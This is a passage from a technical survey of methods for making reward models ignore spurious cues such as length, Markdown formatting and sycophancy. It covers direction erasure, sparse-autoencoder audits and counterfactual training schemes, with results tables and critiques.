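| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

These results support the division less clearly than Fein and colleagues suggest. The score for style also falls close to chance after one removal step, and the highest remaining score, 0.77, is for length in the smallest Skywork model. The sycophancy result is more informative. Its classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, and in most of the reward models it did little better than chance even before any direction was removed. If the embedding barely distinguishes the two, removing a single direction cannot stop the harmful agreement and keep the helpful kind.

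### Choosing directions by their effect on the reward

The direction that best represents an attribute may have little influence on the reward. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of a good answer and a faulty one of similar length and structure, with faults such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. It averaged the shift in the embedding from good to faulty answers and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the reward head's weights. Across eight reward models, the cosine averaged −0.05. When the paper used only the pairs where the reward model wrongly preferred the faulty answer, the cosine averaged 0.24. Some increase is automatic, because the shift raises the score in each of those pairs.

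Removing three or four such directions from each head raised accuracy on the targeted faults by 21.1 points on average. Removing a single style direction, found by comparing long and short good answers, lowered it by 0.8 points. The main edits used $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.5, depending on the model. Any value above 1 reverses the head's weight along the direction instead of just erasing it. With $\alpha = 2.5$, a feature that used to add one point now subtracts 1.5. Penalising the feature could cause new errors when a good answer happens to have it.

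In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing a direction. They trained an encoder with a separate coordinate for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence. The encoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few learned features. Editing the head along the encoder's direction for an attribute improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by only about half a point each. Editing along the covariance between the embedding and the attribute's coordinate improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. For a yes-or-no attribute, this covariance points the same way as the difference of means. The covariance captures everything that varies with the attribute in the data, which may explain both its larger effect and its greater risk of contamination.

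Combining several edits raised accuracy most on a set of pairs where style conflicts with people's preferences, from an average of 32.8 to 50.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the reward models had on average stopped following style but had not become good at finding the better answer.

The edits also helped in policy training. Using the edited reward model instead of the unedited one shortened a Qwen3-4B policy's answers from an average of 331 words to 285 and raised their quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a Llama policy, quality was unchanged, but ratings of unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy fell. The lower sycophancy rating does not contradict the result of Fein and colleagues, because it does not measure whether the policy also became less willing to accept correct suggestions.

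### Neurons that respond to style

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervened earlier in the network. They looked for individual neurons whose activity correlates with five features of style: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that also appear in the prompt. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value.

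The neurons were mostly in the early layers of the two reward models tested. The one exception was word overlap in FsfairX, which Shinoda and colleagues suspect is due to summarisation data in its training. *SteerRM* (2026) also found formatting features concentrated in shallow layers. These locations fit the idea that such cues are easy to extract, but they don't show how much the reward depends on them.

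The intervention affected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085 per cent of those in FsfairX. It had small effects on benchmarks. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent for GRM and fell from 49.8 to 49.0 per cent for FsfairX. Both models became slightly less accurate on pairs where the preferred response had fewer paragraphs. A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part to 59.6 per cent, but lowered it from 88.4 to 82.4 per cent on the easy part, where the better answer has the richer style. The neuron edits mostly avoided this trade-off, perhaps because they changed so little.

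Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label preference pairs, then trained language models directly on those pairs. With labels from the edited FsfairX, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model rose from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent. Yet FsfairX preferred the longer response about as often as before, in 63.2 per cent of pairs before the edit and 63.4 per cent afterwards. Either its preference for length depends little on the edited neurons, or later layers recover the length of a response from other parts of the network. The second explanation would not apply to an edit of the final embedding, because no later layers could recover the length.

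## Sparse autoencoders as a tool for finding spurious features

A tester has to name an attribute before fitting a probe to it or erasing its direction, but can train a sparse autoencoder without labels for length, tone or any other attribute. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and represents each embedding using a few of them. The tester can then search the dictionary for features that should not affect the reward.

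### Rewriting an embedding as a few features

An encoder turns the embedding $h$ into a longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the embedding, $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $d_j$ is the direction in the embedding that belongs to feature $j$. Training minimises

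$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. *SteerRM* uses dictionaries of 131,072 features for embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and only about 34 to 50 features are active at a time in the layers it edits.

If the autoencoder rewrites the final embedding and the reward model has a linear head with weights $w$, the reward splits into contributions from the features:

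$$r = \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot (h - \hat h) + \text{constant}$$

When a linear reward head with weights $w$ reads the embedding $h$ directly, a sparse autoencoder feature with decoder direction $d_j$ adds its activation times $w \cdot d_j$ to the reward. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and $w \cdot d_j = 0.5$ adds 2 points. The term $w \cdot (h - \hat h)$ is the part of the reward that the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ misses. Most studies apply the autoencoder to an earlier layer, where this formula does not hold because later layers transform the features before they reach the head. The tester then has to change a feature and score the response again to measure its effect on the reward.

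A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for a property nobody thought to look for, if the property recurs in the data and has its own direction in the embedding. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the embedding, not to explain the reward. It may therefore never learn a feature for a cue that accounts for little of the variation in the embeddings, even if the reward head gives that cue a large weight.

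### From a list of features to a change in reward

An audit begins by encoding preferred and rejected responses and ranking features by the difference. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, then trained an autoencoder on each model's hidden states. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activations on preferred and rejected responses, its score is

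$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $a_i^+ + a_i^-$ over all features. With $C = 100$, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, so a handful of chance activations cannot put it at the top of the list.

The tester next reads the texts that activate each top feature most strongly. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o do this and rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, then kept the 32 features that scored 5. This filter discards features that separate preferred from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety, and a tester looking for spurious features would examine those.

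To test whether the reward depends on a feature, the tester sets the feature's activation to zero, decodes the result, runs the remaining layers and compares the new reward with the old one. This test is essential because the ranking, like a probe's accuracy, can't establish this.

Shi and colleagues tested their features by changing the reward models' training data. They removed the 4 per cent of pairs with the weakest safety signal, as measured by the 32 features, and trained new reward models on the rest. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench rose from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent for the larger one. Removing 4 per cent of pairs at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 per cent. Altering the labels of pairs chosen with the same features affected safety accuracy far more than chat accuracy. The features are therefore related to safety, but these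 experiments do not show which of them the original reward models used.

### Turning off Markdown features

SteerRM, published in March 2026, suppresses the spurious features it finds. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting and one without. The method ranks features by how much and how consistently their activation rises when Markdown is present, then sets the top ten to zero in the first ten layers.

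The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench for six reward models based on Llama 3.1. In the normal part, unlike the easy and hard parts, both answers have the same style. The last column gives the accuracy of a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states from every response's hidden state.

| Part of RM-Bench | Original | Ten features suppressed | Average difference subtracted |
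|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
| Normal | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |

Suppression narrowed the gap between the easy and hard parts from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so most of the effect of style remained. The score on the normal part fell by about one point. A reward model based on Gemma, a different language model, showed a similar pattern, gaining 5.7 points on the hard part and losing 4.3 on the easy part.

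SteerRM concludes from the last column that sparse features are necessary, but the comparison is unfair to simple directions. Subtracting the same vector from every response's final embedding would lower all scores equally and change no preference. In earlier layers, the subtraction also shifts plain answers, which have no Markdown to remove, and may produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. For one Skywork model, accuracy became 20.8 per cent on the easy part and 81.5 per cent on the hard part, so the subtraction had reversed the model's preference for style. Fein and colleagues instead erase the direction by projection, which removes only as much of it as each response contains.

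The same features can matter more to one reward model than to another. When the researchers applied the ten features from a Skywork model to the Tulu reward model, accuracy on the hard part rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but accuracy on the easy part fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent. Features selected for Tulu itself changed accuracy much less, to 44.2 per cent on the hard part and 86.4 per cent on the easy part.

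In a test of politeness, phrases such as "glad to help" in the worse answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent. Suppressing politeness features restored it to 66.0 per cent. The test used only 200 answer pairs, so the recovery amounts to ten pairs.

### Preferences that flip after small edits

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies edits that should leave people's preferences unchanged. A reward model $R$ is unstable on a pair if it ranks the responses correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards:

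$$R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r) \quad \text{but} \quad R(\tilde x, \tilde y_c) < R(\tilde x, \tilde y_r)$$

The tilde marks the edited versions. In the paraphrase test, the researchers used gradients to find the five words or word pieces in each response that most influenced the reward. GPT-4o reworded the text at those points, and the process repeated until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better response, such as a note that it might be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one.

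On harmlessness questions from Helpful-Harmless, paraphrasing flipped 38 to 53 per cent of the correct preferences of three reward models, two from Skywork and one called Beaver. The added phrases flipped 33 to 76 per cent. Not all of these flips are clear mistakes. A warning that an answer is misleading is relevant information if the reader believes it. One paraphrase of a measured reply to a user who drinks to relax began with "Wow", a change of tone that could reasonably lower its score.

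The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognise flipped pairs from the differences between the two responses' features. For paraphrases, its accuracy was 92 to 95 per cent with sparse features and 51 to 56 per cent with raw hidden states. For added phrases, it was 94 to 96 per cent with sparse features and 69 to 79 per cent with raw hidden states. Sparse features also did better in a third test, on a reward model whose training data had been deliberately corrupted.

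Some of the classifier's success came from recognising how GPT-4o writes. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy for one Skywork model fell from 94.6 to 72.5 per cent. The comparison may also favour sparse features for a reason other than sparsity. The researchers computed sparse features for each token and then averaged them, but averaged the raw hidden states directly. A feature that activates on one odd word still shows up in the averaged features, but its signal may be too weak to detect in the averaged hidden state. None of the controls applied a nonlinear step to each token before averaging.

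The study tests two corrections. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose average activation rises most after the edits. Residual correction leaves the reward model alone and adds a learned adjustment to its score:

$$r' = r + u \cdot \mathrm{norm}(z) + c$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}(z)$ is the rescaled activations. Training adjusts the weights $u$ and the constant $c$ so that edited pairs are ranked correctly again while scores on ordinary pairs hardly change. The table shows the percentage of flipped pairs that each method corrected and the method's accuracy on ordinary pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly.

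| Reward model and edit | Steering: flips corrected | Steering: ordinary pairs | Residual: flips corrected | Residual: ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, paraphrase | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Llama, added phrases | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen, paraphrase | 44.0 | 76.8 | 33.3 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, added phrases | 60.5 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

Residual correction works well against added phrases. It also corrected 68.7 per cent of the Skywork-Llama model's flips when the researchers used new phrases with a different vocabulary. Neither residual correction nor steering fixes most of the paraphrases in the table. Steering also lowered the Skywork-Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench2 from 83.0 per cent to below 60 per cent, whereas residual correction left it almost unchanged.

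### Features trained to match named attributes

Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have no feature that matches the attribute a tester cares about. Liu and colleagues, who released BiasReducer in September 2026, looked for the feature that best tracked each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The average correlation between these features and the measured attributes was 0.26. BiasReducer uses separate coordinates trained with labels, which raise the average to 0.55. For length, the labels are differences in word count, along with rewrites that make an answer longer or shorter. Another coordinate captures the changes that all rewrites share, which keeps those changes out of the coordinates for the named attributes.

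The method prepares an edit of the reward head for each attribute in advance. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking doesn't use data on which responses people preferred. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Further training on augmented preference pairs raised accuracy on the same benchmarks by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points.

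These benchmarks favour methods that penalise style. Arena-StyleConflict, for example, contains only pairs in which the response people preferred was shorter and had no more Markdown than the other. BiasReducer chooses edit strengths that keep the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pairs within a fixed limit. But its developers chose the seven attributes it targets, so it cannot discover other spurious features.

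### Reward models built on sparse features

Some reward models use sparse features from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, which places a frozen sparse encoder at the middle layer of a language model and discards the layers above it. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, so each feature's weight shows its influence on the reward. For example, a feature that GPT-4o labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the rewards of safe answers to safety questions and left other rewards almost unchanged.

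This transparency did not lower accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model almost twice its size. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder replaced the trained one.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) uses sparse features to train a reward model with less than 1 per cent of the trainable parameters of most alternatives. It compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then selects the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small network then learns a reward from the embedding's inner products with these 256 feature directions. Because the method selects features by this difference alone, it can select a stylistic cue as easily as truthfulness.

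### A marker of good reasoning that tracked finished answers

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta et al., 2026) shows how easily a feature that predicts high reward can mislead. The researchers collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning and trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1's hidden states for these texts. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. It was 0.005 for all 16,384 features, but rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them onto a map.

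Much of this rise comes from choosing features and measuring their success on the same data. The researchers also tested whether a classifier needed any access to reasoning to separate high-reward from low-reward solutions well. A classifier that counted words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Another reached 0.70 using only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether its final answer was in a box. Of the high-reward solutions, 99 per cent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. The typical high-reward solution was more than twice as long as the typical low-reward one.

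A further control used a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. None of its features met the threshold for separating the groups, and even the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The clear clusters appeared only with an autoencoder trained on the selected solutions. A fuller test would be to train an identical autoencoder on solutions not filtered by reward.

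Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Completeness explains part of the separation, but perhaps less than they suggest. The AUROC of 0.70 has a reported spread of 0.20, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and answer formatting. The groups must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because the problems differ in subject or difficulty. The study examines a language model's hidden states and does not suppress any features, so it does not show that any reward model relies on these cues. But it shows why researchers need to compare a feature that separates good answers from bad ones with simple properties of the text before calling it a reasoning feature.

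### Labels that miss the cue

Reading thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one. These descriptions can leave out the spurious cue an audit is looking for. One SteerRM feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, but GPT-4o-mini described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". It described another, which responds to Markdown emphasis marks, as references to data structures and functions in programming, so searching the descriptions for "formatting" would find neither feature.

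SAFER's top-ranked feature has a similar problem. GPT-4o described it as engaging in or promoting harmful or discriminatory content, yet its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the preferred responses, which were usually the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 features with human ratings and found that over 80 per cent were identical. But the ratings measured how relevant a feature was to safety, which is easier to judge than whether it marks harmful advice or a warning against it.

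### Errors in the reconstruction

Replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction changes the reward even if no feature is suppressed. In SteerRM's tests on a Skywork model, the change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points in the first ten layers and became much less predictable in later layers. The autoencoders were trained on the original Llama model, which probably differs more from the reward model in its later layers. When two responses have similar scores, an error of this size can reverse the preference. SteerRM compares its edited models with the unedited originals, so its results combine the effects of removing Markdown features and of reconstruction.

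*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a control that suggests reconstruction matters a great deal. The control repeated feature steering on one reward model with 200 random features. On paraphrases, the random features corrected 34.8 per cent of flips and the selected ones 35.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 86.7 per cent with random features and 84.8 per cent with selected ones. Most of the benefit on paraphrases and most of the harm on ordinary pairs therefore did not depend much on which features were suppressed. The paraphrasing procedure stops as soon as a preference flips, which often leaves the two scores close together, so almost any disturbance would flip some preferences back. The choice of features did matter for added phrases, where the selected features corrected 50.4 per cent of flips and the random ones 27.0 per cent.

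A tester can avoid most of this problem by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original hidden state, $h' = h - z_j d_j$. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any change in reward comes from the feature's direction.

### Sparse features compared with simple directions

The fairest direct comparison in favour of sparse features comes from residual correction. With the same method and reward model, an adjustment learned from sparse features corrected 92.0 per cent of flips caused by added phrases and 26.6 per cent of those caused by paraphrases. An adjustment learned from raw hidden states corrected 74.9 and 18.6 per cent, respectively. The sparse features still had the advantage of a nonlinear step before averaging.

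BiasReducer provides contrary evidence, since edits along its autoencoder's own directions gained far less than edits along covariance directions. None of these experiments compares sparse features with erasure by projection on the same reward model, so there is little reason yet to prefer the more elaborate sparse autoencoder for an attribute that testers can already name.

The stronger argument for sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal cues nobody has identified, but researchers have hardly tested this. SteerRM started with Markdown, BiasReducer with seven chosen attributes, and the instability study with edits its researchers designed. One possible lead is a positively weighted feature in SARM that GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations", although the texts that activate it include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. Scoring the same answers with and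 without that line would show whether SARM rewards the line itself.

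## Counterfactual data augmentation and training for invariance

Counterfactual data augmentation changes a reward model's training data, whereas erasing a direction corrects the model after training. Developers add pairs that break the link between a spurious feature and the preference label, then retrain the model. If the retrained model behaves differently on cases where the feature favors the wrong response, the original model was probably relying on that feature.

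### What retraining can show

In the box example, adding pairs of a large blue box and a small red one only forces size to carry more weight than colour, so colour can keep some influence. A tie is stricter. If a pair contains a large red box and a large blue one, red is worth $b$ points and the target is an even chance for each box, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(b) + \log \sigma(-b)\big]$$

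This loss is 0.69 when $b = 0$ and 1.13 when $b$ is 2 or −2, so minimising it moves the weight on colour towards zero from either side.

A model that fails on reversed pairs may have relied on colour, or it may be unable to judge the size of blue boxes. If the same network succeeds after retraining, the second explanation becomes unlikely. The inference is stronger when the embedding stays frozen and only the head changes, because the embedding must already have contained the size. Failure after retraining is harder to interpret, because the embedding may lack the causal feature, or there may be too few new pairs for a feature that is hard to extract, as in some of the experiments by Cruz and colleagues. The comparison also needs a control model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, like the one in the RewardExplainer experiments.

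The method comes from text classification. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* cites 2019 work by Kaushik and colleagues, who used minimally different texts to isolate individual features. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "dull" in a film review reverses the sentiment but leaves the subject and length almost unchanged.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Developers can add useful training pairs without rewriting any responses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines each prompt with responses borrowed from other prompts. A response to the prompt is labeled as preferred to any borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled as a tie. Borrowing four responses, two preferred and two rejected, gives each prompt 14 new comparisons, eight with a winner and six ties.

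For example, suppose that preferred responses usually contain bold text and rejected ones do not. The bold response wins when the prompt's own preferred response is paired with a borrowed rejected one, and the plain response wins when the prompt's own rejected response is paired with a borrowed preferred one. The two cases are equally common, so bold text does not predict the winner in the new comparisons. The same holds for any property that does not depend on the prompt, including properties nobody has noticed.

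It does not hold for sycophancy, which is a relation between the response and the prompt. A response taken from another prompt rarely agrees with what this user said, so in the new comparisons, agreement with the user appears almost only in the preferred responses. This could strengthen the shortcut.

Liu and colleagues trained their models on about 700,000 preference pairs from eight datasets. They added only the new comparisons on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the target, bringing the total to 2.4 million examples. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. The largest gain was on the harder chat questions, from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent.

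For more direct evidence, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses and trained both an ordinary reward model and one with borrowed responses on this data. Each model then chose the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which had the prefix. The model with borrowed responses chose prefixed answers less often than the ordinary model. The ordinary model had therefore learned to reward the prefix, even though only a tenth of the preferred responses contained it.

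The researchers also trained policies on answers that each reward model had ranked. The average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 per cent, but from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent after a statistical adjustment for length. Most of the benefit was therefore that the policy gave shorter answers of similar quality. Leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted rate only to 51.7 per cent, so the comparisons with a winner accounted for most of the improvement.

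### Changing one quality at a time

Borrowed responses teach a reward model to recognise relevance, but do little to teach it to tell a good relevant answer from a mediocre one. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that teach this distinction. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is given a question and its two answers and lists five causal attributes. For one request, a table of two causes of global warming, the attributes were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

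The language model then rewrites the answers, changing one attribute at a time. It improves the rejected answer or damages the preferred one. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two becomes the preferred response. In one rewrite with damaged accuracy, greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter". These causal pairs teach the reward model to respond to each attribute separately.

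Neutral pairs teach it to ignore everything else. Crome takes two answers to the same question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about global warming are equally useless to someone who wants a pancake recipe, however well written one of them is. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

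where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\lambda$ is 1. As in RRM, an ordinary reward model first filters out new pairs that it already handles well. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, which has some 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

### Why the ties need no list of biases

Suppose a reward model scores an answer one point higher for using bullet points, whatever the question. If only one of two equally useless answers uses them, their scores differ by that point, and the tie loss pushes the difference towards zero. It does the same to a preference for emojis, a stock opening phrase or a pattern that the rewriting model tends to produce, without anyone having to name these features in advance.

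The ties have a gap, however. Let $R$ be 1 if an answer is relevant to the question and 0 if it is not, let $q$ be its quality and let $s$ record whether it has bullet points. The reward

$$r = R\,(a\,q + b\,s)$$

gives every irrelevant answer a score of 0, so it satisfies all the ties for any value of $b$. It still pays $b$ points for bullet points in relevant answers, which are the only ones that matter in practice. The ties rule out a preference that applies to every question, but a network could learn to apply the preference only to relevant answers. Whether it does so is a matter for experiment.

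Crome's developers also prove a theorem about the causal pairs. It assumes an ideal rewriter, which changes one of $k$ causal attributes and none of the $\ell$ spurious ones. With $m$ such pairs, the error in the learned weights is at most proportional to

$$\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

The number of spurious attributes has little effect. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 raises the second term by only about 41 per cent. This result depends partly on the proof's learning rule, which picks the solution with the smallest total weight. In an ideal causal pair, both answers have the same spurious attributes, so any weight on those attributes cancels and training on the pair does not penalise it. The learning rule removes that weight. Real training also includes the original preference pairs, which favour the shortcut, and this is a reason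 to add the neutral pairs.

### What Crome improved

The table compares versions of the three methods that score each answer separately, all built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback. reWordBench consists of RewardBench questions with changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Crome's developers rebuilt the benchmark from its published description because the original data were not public.

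| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench: chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench: safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| RewardBench: average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Accuracy on new pairs from UltraFeedback is nearly the same for all three models, as expected if the ordinary model's shortcuts work on that dataset. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes entirely from safety, and it is about one point behind on average in the other three categories. The safety gain may come more from what the causal pairs taught Crome about harmful content than from relying less on a shortcut. Crome's lead on reWordBench is better evidence of robustness, because most of the changes in that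 benchmark should not affect which answer is better.

Every version of Crome with neutral pairs did better than the one with causal pairs alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. The ties that did best on reWordBench were made by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content, while keeping its original style as far as possible. These ties train the reward model on relevant answers, which the unrelated-question ties do not, but they depend on the rewriter matching the content exactly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports that the match was imperfect.

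Crome's results also depend on which language model writes the pairs. In a version that reads both answers together, Crome led RRM by 8.0 points on reWordBench. The lead shrank to 3.2 points when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs, so some of the benefit comes from the knowledge or skill of the model that writes them.

In a safety test with harmful prompts, each reward model selected one of several answers from the same language model. As the number of answers increased from two to 32, the share of selected answers that were harmful rose less with Crome (from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent) than with the ordinary reward model (from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent).

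### Penalising correlations with named features

Other methods keep the original data and change the loss. PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, requires a list of shortcuts and a way to measure each one. A program counts the characters in a response and the share of distinct words, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. If $\Phi_j$ is the measurement for shortcut $j$, PRISM computes the similarity of the two responses in a pair as

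$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets the scale. $K$ is 1 when the two responses have identical measurements and approaches 0 as they diverge. The training loss, averaged over pairs, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

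Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ requires the preferred response to win by a larger margin when the two responses are similar in length, tone and so on, so that shortcuts cannot distinguish them. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut across a batch of responses. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the subtraction has only a small effect. For two responses with equal scores, it raises the strength of the training signal from 0.50 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

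Ye and colleagues derive the similarity term from the theory of group-invariant kernels. They treat operations such as lengthening a response or changing its tone as a mathematical group, and seek a reward that stays the same under all of them. In a group, every operation must have an exact inverse. Text edits often lack one, since a deleted paragraph cannot be recovered from the remaining text.

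PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, the ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero.

Style still had a large effect on PRISM's judgements. PRISM scored 90.6 per cent on the easy part of RM-Bench but 46.9 per cent on the hard part, where the better answer has the plainer style. A Skywork model built on the same language model scored 89.0 and 46.6 per cent. One explanation is that Markdown, which varies a great deal in RM-Bench, was not among the listed shortcuts. Another is that a correlation across all responses combines reward differences between questions with those between answers to the same question, and only the latter affect which answer wins. The overall correlation can therefore be low even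 when the effect within each pair is strong.

### Splitting the embedding in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid the need for a list. Their method, CausalRM, converts the embedding $h$ into two shorter vectors, a "causal" part $z_c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z_n$ with 512. A linear head computes the reward from $z_c$ alone. The loss is

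$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}_n + \lambda_r \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \lambda_a L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward. The two KL terms keep each part close to random noise, which limits how much information it can carry. The squared term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the embedding, so that neither becomes empty. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of a second head, the adversary, which predicts the preference from $z_n$. The adversary is trained to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it, so anything that helps predict preferences should leave $z_n$.

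This objective separates features that predict the label from features that don't, which is not the same as separating causal features from spurious ones. If every large box in the training data is red, colour predicts the preference perfectly. The adversary would then remove colour from $z_n$, and the reconstruction term would push it into $z_c$, where the reward can use it. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered, but the proof requires that the data come from several environments between which the spurious features vary, and that the learned causal part not depend on the environment. The loss, however, contains no term that compares environments.

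The experimental results are more encouraging than this argument suggests. The researchers added Liu and colleagues' prefix to 80 per cent of the preferred responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. At test time, they added it to a random 30 per cent of both. They also changed the final answers of mathematics solutions from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and checked whether the reward fell or rose accordingly. The table includes Nath and colleagues' contrastive reward model and InfoRM, which compresses the embedding into one small vector and has no adversary. All figures are percentages.

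| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy, no prefix | Dialogue accuracy, planted prefix | Reward fell after right-to-wrong edit | Reward rose after wrong-to-right edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| Contrastive | 71.1 | 62.2 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | 29.1 | 27.6 |
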